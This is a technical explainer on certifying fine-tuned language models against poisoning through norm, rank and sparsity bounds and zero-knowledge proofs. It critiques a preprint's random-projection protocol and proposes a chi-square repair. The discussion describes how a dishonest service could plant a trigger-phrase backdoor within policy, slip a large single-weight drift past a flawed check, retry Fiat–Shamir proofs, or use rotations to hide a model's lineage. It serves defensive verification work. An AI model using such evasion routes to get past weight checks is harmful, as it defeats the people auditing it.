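# Verifying that a fine-tuned model stayed close to its base model: norm, rank and sparsity certificates

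## What a closeness certificate claims

A closeness certificate is evidence that a fine-tuned model differs from its base model by no more than an agreed amount. Fine-tuning means training an existing model, the base model, further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular task. Many organisations use an outside service for this, and then have to trust the service's account of how it changed the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

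Suppose an insurer wants a language model to answer its customers' queries. It sends a service a few thousand example conversations and permits only a LoRA update of rank 4. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the base weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them, called the adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-4 adapter consists of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 4 and 4 by 4,096. Their product is as large as the original matrix, but only 32,768 numbers determine it, compared with about 16.8 million in the original. An honest service could add this product to the base weights and deliver the sum, called the merged weights, as an ordinary model file. The insurer's service instead retrains every weight, partly on examples of its own choosing, and returns a file of the same size and format.

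*vTune*, a proposal for checking fine-tuning services, describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer submits a dataset and gets back a model, or only access to one. The provider may have a motive to cut corners or skip the training altogether, and the customer is badly placed to notice. A more serious worry is poisoning, which here means fine-tuning that plants behaviour the customer did not ask for, through either corrupted training data or direct edits to the weights.

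The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the word more broadly, for any attack during the training stage. It separates attacks that degrade a model on all inputs from attacks that alter its output on a small set of them. NIST notes that general degradation usually shows up in standard performance metrics. A backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, may not. The insurer's model could score well on every test question and still approve any claim whose text contains a certain odd phrase.

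A closeness certificate makes a claim about how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The drift, Δ = W* − W0, is the difference between the fine-tuned weights W* and the base weights W0, and it is zero wherever the service left a weight unchanged. Each weight matrix or vector in the model is a block with its own drift. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the blocks include the attention matrices, the feedforward matrices and the table that turns words or word fragments into vectors. A policy lists the limits on each block's drift.

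### Three measures of drift

A closeness certificate can give a limit on the norm, rank or sparsity of a block's drift. A norm bound ε limits the size of the drift, measured by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A rank bound r limits the number of independent directions in the drift. A sparsity bound k limits the number of nonzero entries, which is the number of weights that changed.

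One drift can have a larger norm than another but a lower rank, even when both change the same number of entries. Let drift A have the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0). It changes two entries, and its norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. For an input (x, y), it shifts the first component of the output by 3x + 4y and leaves the second unchanged. Since the output moves in only one direction, the rank is 1. Let drift B have the rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). It also changes two entries, and its norm is √0.02, about 0.14. But it shifts the first component by 0.1x and the second by 0.1y, so the two can move independently and the rank is 2.

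| Drift | Rows | Norm | Rank | Changed entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4), (0, 0) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) | 0.14 | 2 | 2 |
| C | (0.01, 0.01), (0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 1 | 4 |

A policy that allows a norm of at most 1 accepts B and rejects A, while a policy that allows rank 1 does the reverse. A policy that allows two changed entries accepts both but rejects C, which has rank 1 and the smallest norm of the three but changes all four entries. So a verifier who has checked one measure cannot in general infer another from it.

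The one exception is that if only k entries changed, the rank of the change is at most k, because a matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank 1 and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. This bound helps little for large blocks. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has rank at most 4,096 anyway, so a limit of 10,000 changed entries doesn't restrict its rank.

Each measure also misses some information about the change. A norm of 5 may come from one weight that moved by 5 or from a million weights that each moved by 0.005. In the insurer's case, a rank bound of 4 on each matrix would very likely expose the service, since unrestricted retraining tends to move a large matrix in far more than four directions. The same bound would not expose the service if it trained a rank-4 adapter and then multiplied it by a thousand, because scaling doesn't change the rank.

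These three measures are chosen to match common fine-tuning methods. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Integrity* that LoRA keeps the rank low by construction, and that regularised training, which penalises large changes, tends to keep the norm small. They pair the sparsity bound with prompt and prefix tuning, which alter a small group of parameters. An honest fine-tuner can therefore often name a bound before training begins.

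### Who proves what to whom

An insurer that holds both the base and the fine-tuned weights can subtract one from the other and needs no cryptography. Verification is harder when a service keeps the fine-tuned weights secret and sells only access to the model. Shang, Yu and Chen, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, address this case in a preprint. Its two versions state some theorems differently and report different experiments. One describes tests on synthetic benchmarks and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the other reports results for a transformer with seven billion weights, an image classifier and a small feedforward network.

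Fine-tuning integrity is the task of verifying that a model differs from a trusted base model only in ways that a policy permits, without revealing the weights. The provider releases the base model. The fine-tuner turns it into W* and supplies a proof that its changes obey the policy. The verifier, who might be a regulator, an auditor or a platform operator, checks the proof and accepts or rejects the model. In the example, the verifier would be the insurer or an auditor it hires.

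Shang and colleagues assume an adversarial fine-tuner that knows every base weight. It may poison the training data, edit weights by hand, or tailor its proof to the finished model. It may also misstate the kind of update it made, as the insurer's service does. The verifier sets the policy based on outside requirements, such as a contract or a regulation, and the fine-tuner cannot change it. The scheme assumes sound implementations and good randomness but does not require trusted hardware.

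Everyone trusts the provider, and all the bounds measure distance from the base model W0. If the base model already contains a backdoor, a fine-tuned copy can keep it and still pass. A service that does no training also passes, because zero drift satisfies every norm, rank and sparsity bound. A closeness certificate therefore can't detect the corner-cutting that *vTune* describes.

The proof must be about particular weights, so the fine-tuner first commits to them with a short string called a commitment. A good commitment is binding, meaning the fine-tuner cannot later claim to have committed to other weights, and hiding, meaning the string reveals nothing about the weights. The provider commits to W0 in the same way.

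A standard example is the Pedersen commitment. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses it for model updates. Two elements g and h of a suitable mathematical group are public. To commit to a whole number x, the prover draws a random number s and publishes g^x · h^s. Weights are fractions, so the prover first rounds them to whole multiples of some small unit. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, and dividing them gives a commitment to the difference. Suppose a base weight is 7 and the fine-tuned weight is 9, with random numbers s and t. Dividing g^9 · h^t by g^7 · h^s gives g^2 · h^(t−s), a commitment to the drift of 2. The verifier can do this division without the prover's help, and learns neither the weights nor the drift.

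The prover must still show that the hidden drift obeys the policy. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true, for instance that a committed number lies in a certain range, without disclosing anything else. Cryptographers define "anything else" precisely using a simulator, a procedure that knows only the public information but produces transcripts that nobody can tell from real ones. The verifier could therefore have got from the simulator anything it could extract from a real proof.

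Shang and colleagues require such proofs to have three further properties, including completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a fine-tuner that follows the protocol and whose drift obeys the policy always gets its proof accepted. Soundness means that a fine-tuner whose drift breaks the policy has only a negligible probability of getting a proof accepted, assuming its computing power is realistic rather than unlimited.

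The last requirement, succinctness, limits proof length and checking time. Both may grow only with the security level, the bound itself (a rank of 8 or 100 changed entries, say) and the logarithm of the number of weights. Doubling a model from seven billion weights to fourteen billion raises the base-2 logarithm from about 33 to about 34, so it hardly affects the verifier. The definition sets no such limit on the fine-tuner, who may have to compute over every weight to make the proof.

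The preprint offers one protocol for each measure and claims that every protocol has all these properties, but its arguments don't support every claim. Norm proofs for model updates predate the preprint and come from federated learning, where many clients train on their own data and send updates to one server. In *RoFL* (2021), Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues had clients prove in zero knowledge that their updates stayed under a norm bound, and Zhu and colleagues later made such proofs more efficient. *Armadillo* (2025) and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) continue that work with protocols in which each client commits to its update and proves a statement about its norm.

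### A certificate is not a detector

A detector for poisoned models examines a model or its weights and returns a score, and the user treats the model as suspect if the score exceeds some threshold. Unlike a closeness certificate, the score is a guess about whether the model is poisoned, and its quality depends on how closely the model resembles those the developers used to tune the detector. The detector will miss some poisoned models and flag some clean ones, at rates that can only be estimated by experiment.

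A certificate establishes that the fine-tuned model's drift from its base obeys the policy, either because somebody measured the drift or because a sound proof leaves only a tiny chance of error. This requires no guess about poisoning. The chance of error does not depend on whether an attack resembles earlier ones, because the certificate concerns the weights and not anyone's purpose in changing them. Shang and colleagues describe their method as enforcing a policy "rather than inferring model intent".

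A verifier can reject a harmless model and accept a poisoned one. Suppose the insurer's service had trained an honest adapter of rank 16 because rank 4 gave poor answers. The update is harmless, but the certificate rightly fails because the insurer allowed only rank 4. Now suppose the service had planted its trigger phrase with a rank-4 adapter. The update obeys the policy, so the service can honestly prove that it does, and the verifier accepts a poisoned model. The cryptography works correctly in both cases. Rejection means that the model broke a limit or that its maker failed to prove otherwise, not that anyone poisoned it.

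Shang and colleagues write that the certificate "does not guarantee correctness or benign behavior of the resulting model", and they leave behavioural testing and safety evaluation to other tools. Their reason is that a small change in the weights of a nonlinear network can produce a disproportionate change in what the model does.

Shang and colleagues expect the bounds to hinder attackers. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning produces drift of small norm and low effective rank, and sparse changes when the method uses adapters, while planting a backdoor or removing safety training typically takes coordinated changes across several layers or large changes to particular weights. An attacker would then have to either weaken the attack until it fits the policy or break the policy and risk rejection. This argument depends on an empirical premise about what attacks require, which no proof about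 norms or ranks can settle. Shang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the permitted drift may still cause undesirable behaviour.

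## Comparing the two sets of weights directly

Suppose the insurer's contract requires the service to deliver the fine-tuned model as a file. The insurer already has a copy of the base model, so a short program can check all three bounds.

### From two files to three numbers

The insurer can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the base model by its cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A name is not enough, because a publisher may release several revisions under one name.
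2. Match the tensors, the stored arrays of numbers that make up the blocks, by name and shape. If a tensor is missing, extra or resized, subtraction cannot describe the change, and the insurer should reject the model unless the policy allows for it.
3. Compare the hashes of the two copies of every tensor that the service claims to have left frozen. If they match, that block's drift is zero.
4. Subtract the base tensor from the fine-tuned one for every other block. In the same pass, add up the squares of the differences and count the differences that are not zero. The square root of the sum is the norm, and the count is the number of changed weights.
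5. Compute the singular values of each drift matrix to find its rank.

Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, the drift with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0) has singular values 5 and 0, so its norm is 5 and its rank is 1. On a real model the computed values are seldom exactly zero, partly because a service that merges an adapter rounds the merged weights. The insurer therefore needs a threshold below which it treats a singular value as zero.

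Both files should also store weights at the same precision. If the publisher released the base at 32 bits per weight and the service delivers the fine-tuned model at 16, rounding alone will change a large share of the weights and make the count in step 4 useless. The insurer can avoid this by rounding its own copy of the base the same way before subtracting. It should also compare the files that hold no weights, such as the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments, because a service could change the model's answers by altering those files without any drift in the weights.

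### When the adapter arrives separately

A service that trained a LoRA adapter may deliver only the adapter and leave the insurer to merge it. The insurer then adds it to its own copy of the base model, so it knows that nothing else changed. If B is the matrix with r columns and A the one with r rows, a block's drift is BA times a scale factor from the adapter's settings. The factor is commonly alpha divided by the rank, so an alpha of 16 at rank 8 doubles the product. An insurer that left out the factor would then report half the true norm.

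The rank is at most r by construction, but the norm and the singular values still need computing. Multiplying out BA and decomposing the full matrix would waste most of the work. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a standard shortcut based on the QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into a factor Q, whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, and a small triangular factor R. They factor B as Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A as Q₂R₂. Then

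BA = Q₁ (R₁R₂ᵀ) Q₂ᵀ.

The bracket is an r × r matrix. Multiplying it by Q₁ and Q₂ᵀ places it in a larger space without stretching anything, so BA has the same nonzero singular values as the bracket.

A rank-1 case is small enough to check by hand. Let B be the column (3, 4) and A the row (5, 12). Their lengths are 5 and 13, so the bracket is the single number 5 × 13 = 65. The product BA has rows (15, 36) and (20, 48). The squares of its entries add up to 4,225, or 65², so its Frobenius norm is also 65.

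For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the two factorisations take about four million arithmetic operations, while finding the singular values of the full matrix takes more than a hundred billion. The insurer still has to multiply out BA to count the changed entries. Usually nearly all of them have changed, since a low-rank product can alter every entry.

### What the comparison costs

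A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so the insurer has to read 32 gigabytes for the pair. This takes 16 seconds on a drive assumed to read two gigabytes per second, and under three minutes on one a tenth as fast. Each weight needs a subtraction, a squaring, an addition and a comparison with zero, for a total of 32 billion operations. A processor that does ten billion a second finishes in about three seconds, so the drive limits the speed of the check. The program can work through one tensor at a time, so it never needs to hold a whole model in memory.

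Finding the rank of merged weights takes longer. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, a model of this size, has 32 layers, each with three large feedforward matrices measuring 14,336 by 4,096 (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *Independence Tests for Language Models*). The usual method for computing singular values takes roughly 4mn² operations on an m by n matrix, or nearly 10¹² for each of these. All 96 feedforward matrices need about 9 × 10¹³ operations, which would take around 15 minutes assuming a hundred billion operations per second.

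An insurer that only wants to know whether the rank exceeds 4 can find out with much less computation. It multiplies the drift matrix by five random vectors and checks whether the five results are linearly independent. They never are if the rank is 4 or less, and they almost always are if it is higher. This takes about ten operations per weight, or 80 billion for the whole model, though the insurer must again choose a threshold to account for rounding.

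Comparing singular values also takes longer in practice than computing one-pass measures such as the norm. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compared pairs of 30-million-weight language models on one graphics processor. Cosine similarity between the weights, which also needs only one pass, took 50 milliseconds on average, while comparing singular values took 1,438 milliseconds. The gap should widen with size, because the number of operations per weight needed to compute singular values grows with the width of the matrix.

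### A distance from which base?

All of these numbers depend on the choice of W0. If the insurer subtracts the wrong revision, the difference mixes the service's changes with the publisher's changes between revisions. A real rank-4 update will then most likely appear to have high rank, and the insurer will reject a good model.

The danger is greater if nobody fixed the base in advance. The service could train a poisoned model, publish it under a harmless name, declare it the base and deliver an exact copy, which would show zero drift. The customer should therefore write the hash of the base into the contract before training starts.

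*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives outsourced fine-tuning as a reason to check a model's descent, at delivery and whenever the vendor supplies an update. Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether two models share an ancestor. A hash cannot show this, because any change to the weights changes the hash.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford first measure the distance between two models' weights, summed over the layers. Earlier work had found this distance unreliable because some models are further from their own descendants than from unrelated models. The Stanford group therefore shuffled the order of the hidden units, the internal components of a layer, in one model and measured the distance again. Shuffling increases the distance if one model descends from the other, because their units were lined up beforehand. It makes no systematic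 difference if the models started from separate random weights, since the order of their units was unrelated to begin with.

The test covered all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, of which 69 pairs were related. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and related pairs reached it. Comparing Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.26 and 0.98. A faster variant, which matches individual units between the two models, gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every related pair. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments) since Llama 2.

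Thakur and Khoury compute a score that is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. In each layer, they multiply the feedforward matrix that produces the layer's output by the one that takes its input. They then remove the part of the product that all trained models tend to share, a multiple of the identity matrix, and compare what is left. Against LLaMA-2-7B, the chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and CodeLlama 0.336. They report scores below 0.00005 for all seven independently trained models, but their table lists 0.0004 for one of them. Even 0.0004 is hundreds of times smaller than CodeLlama's score, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the result.

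These tests would catch a service that swapped the agreed model for an unrelated one. They can't replace the hash, because they establish only that two models are related. Two revisions of one base would both count as related to the delivered model, and so would a sibling fine-tuned from the same ancestor. A positive result also doesn't show that the model stayed close to its base, since CodeLlama still counts as related to LLaMA-2 after extensive further training.

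*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that doesn't require the weights. The verifier sends varied prompts to both models and checks whether their outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. Comparing outputs without this baseline can be misleading. In the Stanford experiments, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than two independently trained models' predictions differed from each other.

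### Different weights, same function

Two models can also be far apart in weight space and give identical answers. For example, a tiny network might have one input x and two hidden units. One unit multiplies x by 3, replaces any negative result with zero, and passes on twice the result. The other does the same with 1 and 5. For x = 1, the output is 6 + 5 = 11. Swapping the units changes all four weights, but the output is still 5 + 6 = 11. The drift has a norm of about 5.1, compared with 6.2 for the original weights.

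Rescaling works in a similar way. Raising the 3 to 30 and lowering the matching 2 to 0.2 again leaves the output at 11, although one weight has moved by 27. This requires an activation function that scales in proportion to its input, so it fails for GPT-2, whose smoother activation function doesn't. In Llama-type models, each hidden unit multiplies two signals, and only one of them goes through the activation function. Scaling the other signal up and the unit's output weights down by the same factor leaves the result unchanged, whatever the activation function is.

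Thakur and Khoury tried both changes on 52 pairs of small feedforward networks. Before either change, a test based on Frobenius distance ranked every related pair as closer than every unrelated one. After shuffling, the test did no better than chance, and after strong rescaling it ranked every related pair as further apart than every unrelated one. They also shuffled the feedforward units in LLaMA-2's chat version, and its cosine similarity to the base, which can be at most 1, fell by 0.993 to near zero. When two matrices of equal norm have a cosine near zero, their difference is about 1.4 times as large as either of them. Any sensible norm bound would therefore reject the shuffled model, even though it behaves exactly as before.

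Neither change affects their own score, because multiplying the two matrices cancels the shuffle or scaling in one against its inverse in the other. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses the same cancellation in the attention matrices and compares the singular values of the products.

A third kind of change is a rotation of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that a rotation would destroy their score, but argue that it would also change the output of Llama-type models, because these multiply each coordinate of the vector by its own learned scale during normalisation. However, *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at four bits per weight, first moves those scales into the neighbouring weight matrices. A rotation then leaves the output unchanged, because normalisation only divides the vector by its length and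 a rotation preserves length. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same procedure. Someone could therefore probably use it to prevent the score from detecting a Llama model's descent, although the missing scales would be a clue.

All this matters more for tracing copied models than for closeness certificates. Shuffling increases the measured distance, which helps someone hide a copied model but makes a poisoned model more likely to fail certification. The practical risk is false rejection, for example when an honest service has run its model through a tool like *QuaRot* before delivery. The insurer can ask for the weights from before that step or apply the same transformation to its copy of the base. If the service only reordered the hidden units, the insurer can reorder the base to match and measure the drift from there, because reordering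 doesn't change the function the base computes. On the 30-million-weight models, a test that included such matching took 388 milliseconds.

Changes of architecture are harder to undo. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers started with Mistral-7B's weights and extended the model from 32 layers to 48. Step 2 of the comparison fails here because the added layers have no counterparts in the base.

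### When the fine-tuned weights are secret

An insurer with both files can compare them in minutes on one machine, so a cryptographic proof would add little. If the service keeps W* secret, the two parties could hire an auditor to make the comparison in confidence, but the insurer would have to trust the auditor's report and the service would have to trust the auditor with its weights. If they can't agree on an auditor, the insurer needs a proof.

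## Proving that the total change is small

A service can keep its fine-tuned weights secret and still prove that they are close to the base weights. Proving a norm bound directly means accounting for the squared change of every weight in a block, and a large block has millions of weights. Random projections reduce this work but introduce some chance of error.

### Estimating a norm from random sums

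A random projection of a drift is the sum of its entries after each has been given a random plus or minus sign. If the entries are 3 and 4, the four possible sums are 7, −1, 1 and −7. Their squares are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, the squared norm of the drift. The average square equals the squared norm however many entries the drift has, because the products of different entries cancel out on average. A few dozen sums therefore give a rough estimate of the norm, even for a block with many weights.

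Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, build a proof on this idea. Their text is one of the two versions of the preprint on fine-tuning integrity. A revision written with Yu keeps the protocol but changes the theorem about it. For one block, the protocol works like this:

1. The service publishes commitments to the base weights and the fine-tuned weights.
2. Both parties generate m random vectors r₁, …, r_m. Each has one entry per weight, either +1 or −1.
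3. The service computes the projections zᵢ = ⟨rᵢ, Δ⟩ and commits to each of them.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that every committed zᵢ equals the projection of W* minus the projection of W0.
5. It proves, also in zero knowledge, that every |zᵢ| is at most τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)), where δ is a small error allowance.

The insurer accepts if all these proofs check out. It never sees the projections themselves, only that they lie between −τ and τ.

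The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a random sum is large:

Pr[|z| > t] ≤ 2 exp(−t² / 2‖Δ‖²).

If the norm is at most ε, setting t = τ shows that each projection fails the check with probability at most δ/m, so the probability that any of the m projections fails is at most δ. An honest service therefore passes with probability at least 1 − δ. This already falls short of the preprint's own definition of completeness, which requires an honest service to pass every time.

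Step 2 has to come after step 1. The version by Shang and Chen alone lists the random vectors among the public parameters, which exist before anyone commits. A service that knew 40 vectors in advance could pick any 41 weights and solve 40 linear equations to find a nonzero change to them that makes every projection zero. It could then multiply this change by a million and still pass. The revision fixes this with the Fiat–Shamir transform, a standard method in which the prover derives the random choices by hashing its own commitments, so it can't know them until it has committed.

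Checking step 4 also takes more work than the preprint suggests. The insurer has to regenerate the vectors, and 40 vectors for a 4,096 by 4,096 block contain about 671 million signs. Shang and Chen state that no step of the verification goes through the matrix entries. Checking the proof this way is not succinct in their sense, although the proof itself may be short.

### Why a large drift can pass

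The threshold protects honest services, but soundness is harder to prove. The revision's theorem sets the limit at (1 + γ)ε, where 1 + γ = √(ln(2m/δ) / ln(1/δ)). Drift with a larger norm supposedly passes with probability at most δ, apart from a negligible chance that somebody breaks the cryptography. With m = 40 and δ = 0.005, the threshold τ is 4.40ε and the supposed limit is 1.35ε.

The proof of this theorem uses Hoeffding's inequality backwards. The inequality gives an upper limit on the probability that a projection is large. Shang and Chen apply the same expression as an upper limit on the probability that a projection is small:

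Pr[|zᵢ| ≤ τ] ≤ 2 exp(−τ² / 2‖Δ‖²).

This can't be right, because the right-hand side shrinks as τ grows, which would mean that a projection is less likely to fall below a higher threshold. The next line also wrongly keeps the sign "≤" after replacing ‖Δ‖ with the smaller quantity (1 + γ)ε, which makes the right-hand side smaller.

A drift in a single weight shows that the theorem is false as well as unproved. If the service changes only one weight, by M, the drift has norm M and every projection is M or −M, whatever the random signs are. All the projections therefore pass whenever M is at most τ. With the numbers above, the service can move one weight by 4.40ε with no risk of rejection, but according to the theorem, a drift of that size has at most a 0.5% chance of passing.

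Adding projections makes this worse, because τ rises with m. The service can move the weight by 5.08ε with 1,000 projections and by 6.29ε with a million.

A valid theorem of this kind exists, but its bound is much weaker. The average of z⁴ is at most three times ‖Δ‖⁴, and the Paley–Zygmund inequality then gives a lower bound on the probability that a projection is large. By our calculation, any drift with a norm above about 7.1ε fails with probability at least 99.5% when m = 40 and δ = 0.005. An insurer could therefore still use the protocol to exclude norms above 3 by setting ε to about 0.42, but it would then have to turn away many honest models.

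The version by Shang and Chen alone has a different theorem with a different problem. It defines the norm bound by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any input, although elsewhere it states policies in the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, and the paper wrongly concludes that Hoeffding's inequality holds for either one. For example, a drift that adds 1 to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so it satisfies a bound of ε = 1. But each projection is a sum of 4,096 random signs and typically has a magnitude of around 64, far above a threshold of 4.40. An honest service with this drift would almost certainly fail.

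### A trial that doesn't fit the threshold

The revision also reports an experiment on drifts that exceed the bound. With δ set to 0.005, the verifier rejected 498 of 500 drifts with a norm of 1.5ε. This result does not fit the protocol as described, although it appears to support the theorem strongly.

When a drift is spread evenly over many weights, the distribution of each projection is very nearly normal, with a standard deviation equal to the drift's norm. If the norm is 1.5ε, the probability that a projection exceeds 4.40ε is about 0.34%, and the probability that at least one of 40 does is about 13%. We therefore calculate that the verifier should have rejected about 63 of the 500 drifts.

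Other kinds of drift can't explain the result either. Hoeffding's inequality, used correctly, shows that for any drift of this norm, each projection has at most a 2.7% chance of causing a rejection. With 40 independent projections, the rejection rate is therefore at most 67%, or about 333 of the 500.

Shang and Chen used 40 projections in the revision's GPT-2 experiment. Under the stated rule, they would have needed about 50,000 to reject 498 of 500 evenly spread drifts. Lowering the threshold to about 2.28ε would achieve the same rejection rate with 40 projections, but the verifier would then also reject around 60% of honest drifts whose norm is exactly ε. The experiment probably used a different test from the one described in the text.

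The other version makes the stronger claim that the protocol rejects any drift more than 10% over the bound with confidence 1 − δ for δ below 2⁻³⁰. But with 40 projections and δ = 2⁻³⁰, the threshold rises to 7.10ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of rejecting a drift of 1.1ε is then below one in ten million.

The revised preprint sets m, the number of projections, to 4 ln(1/δ)/ε², rounded up. This rule is flawed because its result depends on the units in which the parties measure the weights. With δ = 0.005 and ε = 3, as in the GPT-2 experiment, it gives three projections, though Shang and Chen used 40. If they had measured the same weights in thousands, ε would be 0.003 and the rule would give over two million. But changing the units doesn't change the model or the chance of detecting a violation, which depends on the ratio of the drift's norm to ε.

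### Adding up the squares

The insurer can get a sound test from these projections by instead comparing the sum of their squares with a threshold, because the squares average out to the squared norm.

Replacing the random signs with random numbers from a standard normal distribution also helps. Each projection of a drift is then exactly normal, with a standard deviation equal to the drift's norm, ‖Δ‖, whether the service changed one weight or all of them. The sum of m squared projections, divided by ‖Δ‖², follows the chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, so the insurer can look up the error rates in standard tables.

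With 40 projections, the quantity has a 0.5% chance of exceeding 66.8 and a 0.5% chance of falling below 20.7. The insurer accepts if z₁² + … + z₄₀² ≤ 66.8ε². A drift with norm ε then passes with probability 99.5%, while a drift with norm about 1.8ε passes with probability 0.5%, since √(66.8/20.7) ≈ 1.8.

We calculated how often each test rejects a drift, using 40 projections and δ = 0.005, and the following table gives the results. The first test compares the largest projection with τ, as in the preprint, and the second uses the sum of their squares.

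| Norm of the drift | Largest projection, drift spread evenly | Largest projection, one changed weight | Sum of squares, any drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.04% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1.35ε | 4% | 0% | 62% |
| 1.5ε | 13% | 0% | 88% |
| 1.8ε | 44% | 0% | 99.5% |
| 2.9ε | 99.6% | 0% | over 99.9% |
| 4ε | over 99.9% | 0% | over 99.9% |

The number of projections required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Separating ε from 1.1ε at the same error rates takes about 1,500 projections, and separating it from 1.01ε takes about 134,000. An insurer could instead accept the wider margin and set the bound lower.

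How small the error rate must be also depends on who draws the vectors. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, a 0.5% chance of error gives little protection. If a dishonest service fails the check, it can commit to the same weights again with fresh random numbers, which changes the hash and therefore the vectors. On average it needs 200 attempts to get a proof through, and it can make them all in private. The insurer can prevent this by allowing only one attempt and drawing the vectors itself after it receives the commitments. Otherwise the chance of error has to be so small, such as 2⁻¹²⁸, that no feasible number of attempts would help. By our calculation, 1,000 projections can still separate ε from about 1.8ε when both error rates are that small.

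### A working version in federated learning

RiseFL, the federated-learning system of Zhu and colleagues, has used the chi-square test since 2023 to check the norms of clients' hidden updates. An update is the difference between a client's weights and the shared ones, so it corresponds to a drift.

The client first commits to every entry of its update. The server then broadcasts a random number, and both sides hash it together with the clients' public keys to produce the seed for the projection vectors. Neither side can steer the result, because the client has already committed and the server can't find a number that leads to vectors of its choice. Zhu and colleagues point out that a server that could choose the vector (1, 0, …, 0) every time might infer the range of the update's first entry.

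The client next commits to each projection. The server can check these commitments against the earlier ones without learning any entry, because Pedersen commitments can be combined. Raising each entry's commitment to the power of the matching vector entry and multiplying the results gives a commitment to the projection. The client then proves that each projection is small enough to square without overflow, commits to the squares, and proves that they are correct. Finally, it gives a single range proof that the sum of the squares is below the threshold.

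The same steps would repair the fine-tuning protocol. A service would keep the commitments and the proofs about the projections, add proofs for the squares, and compare one total with the chi-square threshold.

Zhu and colleagues set the threshold so that an honest client fails with a probability of at most about 2⁻¹²⁸. Because the threshold is so lenient, an update of 1.2 times the bound will very likely pass with 1,000 projections. By our calculation, the chance of passing falls to about one half at 1.3 times the bound and about one in a thousand at 1.4. If the server tolerated 0.5% errors in both directions, the same 1,000 projections could distinguish an update at the bound from one of 1.12 times the bound.

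Zhu and colleagues measure what an attacker gains from this leeway by multiplying an update's norm, relative to the bound, by its chance of passing and finding the largest value. Under an exact check, the largest value is 1, reached by an update right at the bound. Under the chi-square test, it is 1.24 with 1,000 projections, 1.13 with 3,000 and 1.08 with 9,000.

This measure suits federated learning, where the attacker submits updates repeatedly and a rejected update contributes nothing. For a closeness certificate, the insurer needs to know the largest drift that has a real chance of passing even once. With 1,000 projections, that drift is closer to 1.4 times the bound than to 1.24 times.

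### Exact proofs

A prover can also establish the bound exactly, so that the only remaining chance of error is the cryptographic one. *Armadillo* describes such a proof, which starts by turning the inequality into an equation. Lagrange showed in 1770 that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the weights are whole multiples of a small unit, and let B be the norm bound in that unit, chosen so that B is also a whole number. The norm is at most B exactly when there are whole numbers a₁ to a₄ for which

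B² = ‖Δ‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄².

If the drift is (3, 4) and B is 6, the gap is 36 − 25 = 11, which equals 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. The service appends 3, 1, 1 and 0 to the drift and has to prove that the squares of the longer vector (3, 4, 3, 1, 1, 0) add up to 36. If the drift exceeds the bound, the gap is negative and can't be written as a sum of four squares.

The sum of squares is the inner product of the vector with itself. An inner-product argument proves such a product efficiently by repeatedly folding two committed vectors to half their length. For example, both vectors might be (3, 4), and the service might claim that their inner product is 25.

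The service first commits to the two cross products, 3 × 4 = 12 and 4 × 3 = 12. The verifier then picks a random number x, say 2. Both parties replace the first vector with 3 + 4x = 11 and the second with 3x + 4 = 10. If the claim of 25 is true, the product of these new numbers must equal 25x + 12 + 12x², and here 110 = 50 + 12 + 48. If the service had claimed 24 instead, it could have committed to different cross products, but the two sides would be equal for at most two values of x, and the service doesn't know x when it commits.

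The same fold works on long vectors, with each half of the vector taking the place of a single number. A vector with 16.8 million entries shrinks to one number in about 24 rounds, so the proof is short. But the prover and the verifier must still do work proportional to the vector's length.

This argument needs two additions to become a zero-knowledge proof about a norm. First, it takes two separately committed vectors, so a service could commit to a large drift and choose the other vector to get any product it wants. *Armadillo* therefore requires a proof that the two vectors are the same. Second, the folding reveals combinations of the secret entries. To prevent this, the prover adds a random multiple of a random mask to each vector and runs the argument on the masked vectors, with commitments that account for the extra terms.

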